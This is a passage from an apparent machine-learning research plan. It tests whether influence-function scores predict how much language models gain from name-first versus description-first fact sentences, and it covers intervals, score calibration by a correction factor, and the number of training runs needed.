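The name-first set gains 0.05 nats more than the name-only set. The standard error is 0.5/√36 = 0.083, which gives a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.19. This interval lies within the margin of 0.25 that the researchers set beforehand, so the reverse gain counts as negligible. The diluted set gains 0.31 nats more than the name-only set. If its standard error is similar, this difference is clear and confirms that the experiment could detect an effect near the margin.

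The scores also predict the sign of the main effect correctly, because description-first sentences help much more than the name alone. To test the ranking, the researchers should calculate the correlation between scores and gains within each set. A single correlation over all the sentences would be high simply because description-first sentences have high scores and large gains. For example, among the description-first facts, those with higher scores should gain more.

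To check the size, they compare the predicted and measured direct gains after subtracting the name-only results. The prediction is 4.80 nats and the measurement is 5.30, so the scores are about 9% too small. Real errors may be much larger, as they were for EK-FAC in the MAGIC experiments. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. If H is the true curvature and H̃ the approximation, multiplying a training gradient v by H and then by H̃⁻¹ should return v. They choose the factor α that brings α H̃⁻¹Hv as close as possible to v for many training gradients, and multiply the scores by α. The researchers should fix this factor before they see the measured gains.

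If the name-first set had gained 0.60 nats more than the name-only set, with an interval well above the margin, the result would contradict the prediction. The tests with fewer copies could then help identify the cause. A reverse gain that appears after a few copies and grows in proportion to their number would suggest an error in the score itself, perhaps because it leaves out the attention layers. A gain that appears only after many copies would more likely come from the nonlinear learning that Grosse and colleagues warned about. Telling these causes apart would take more runs, with about 90 seeds, because a proportional gain would be only 0.15 nats after 5 copies.

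The full set of 36 seeds, with six models per seed, takes 216 training runs. Researchers have already done more than this with small models. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models. To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues removed the most influential examples for each query and retrained 1,800 times for each method they compared.
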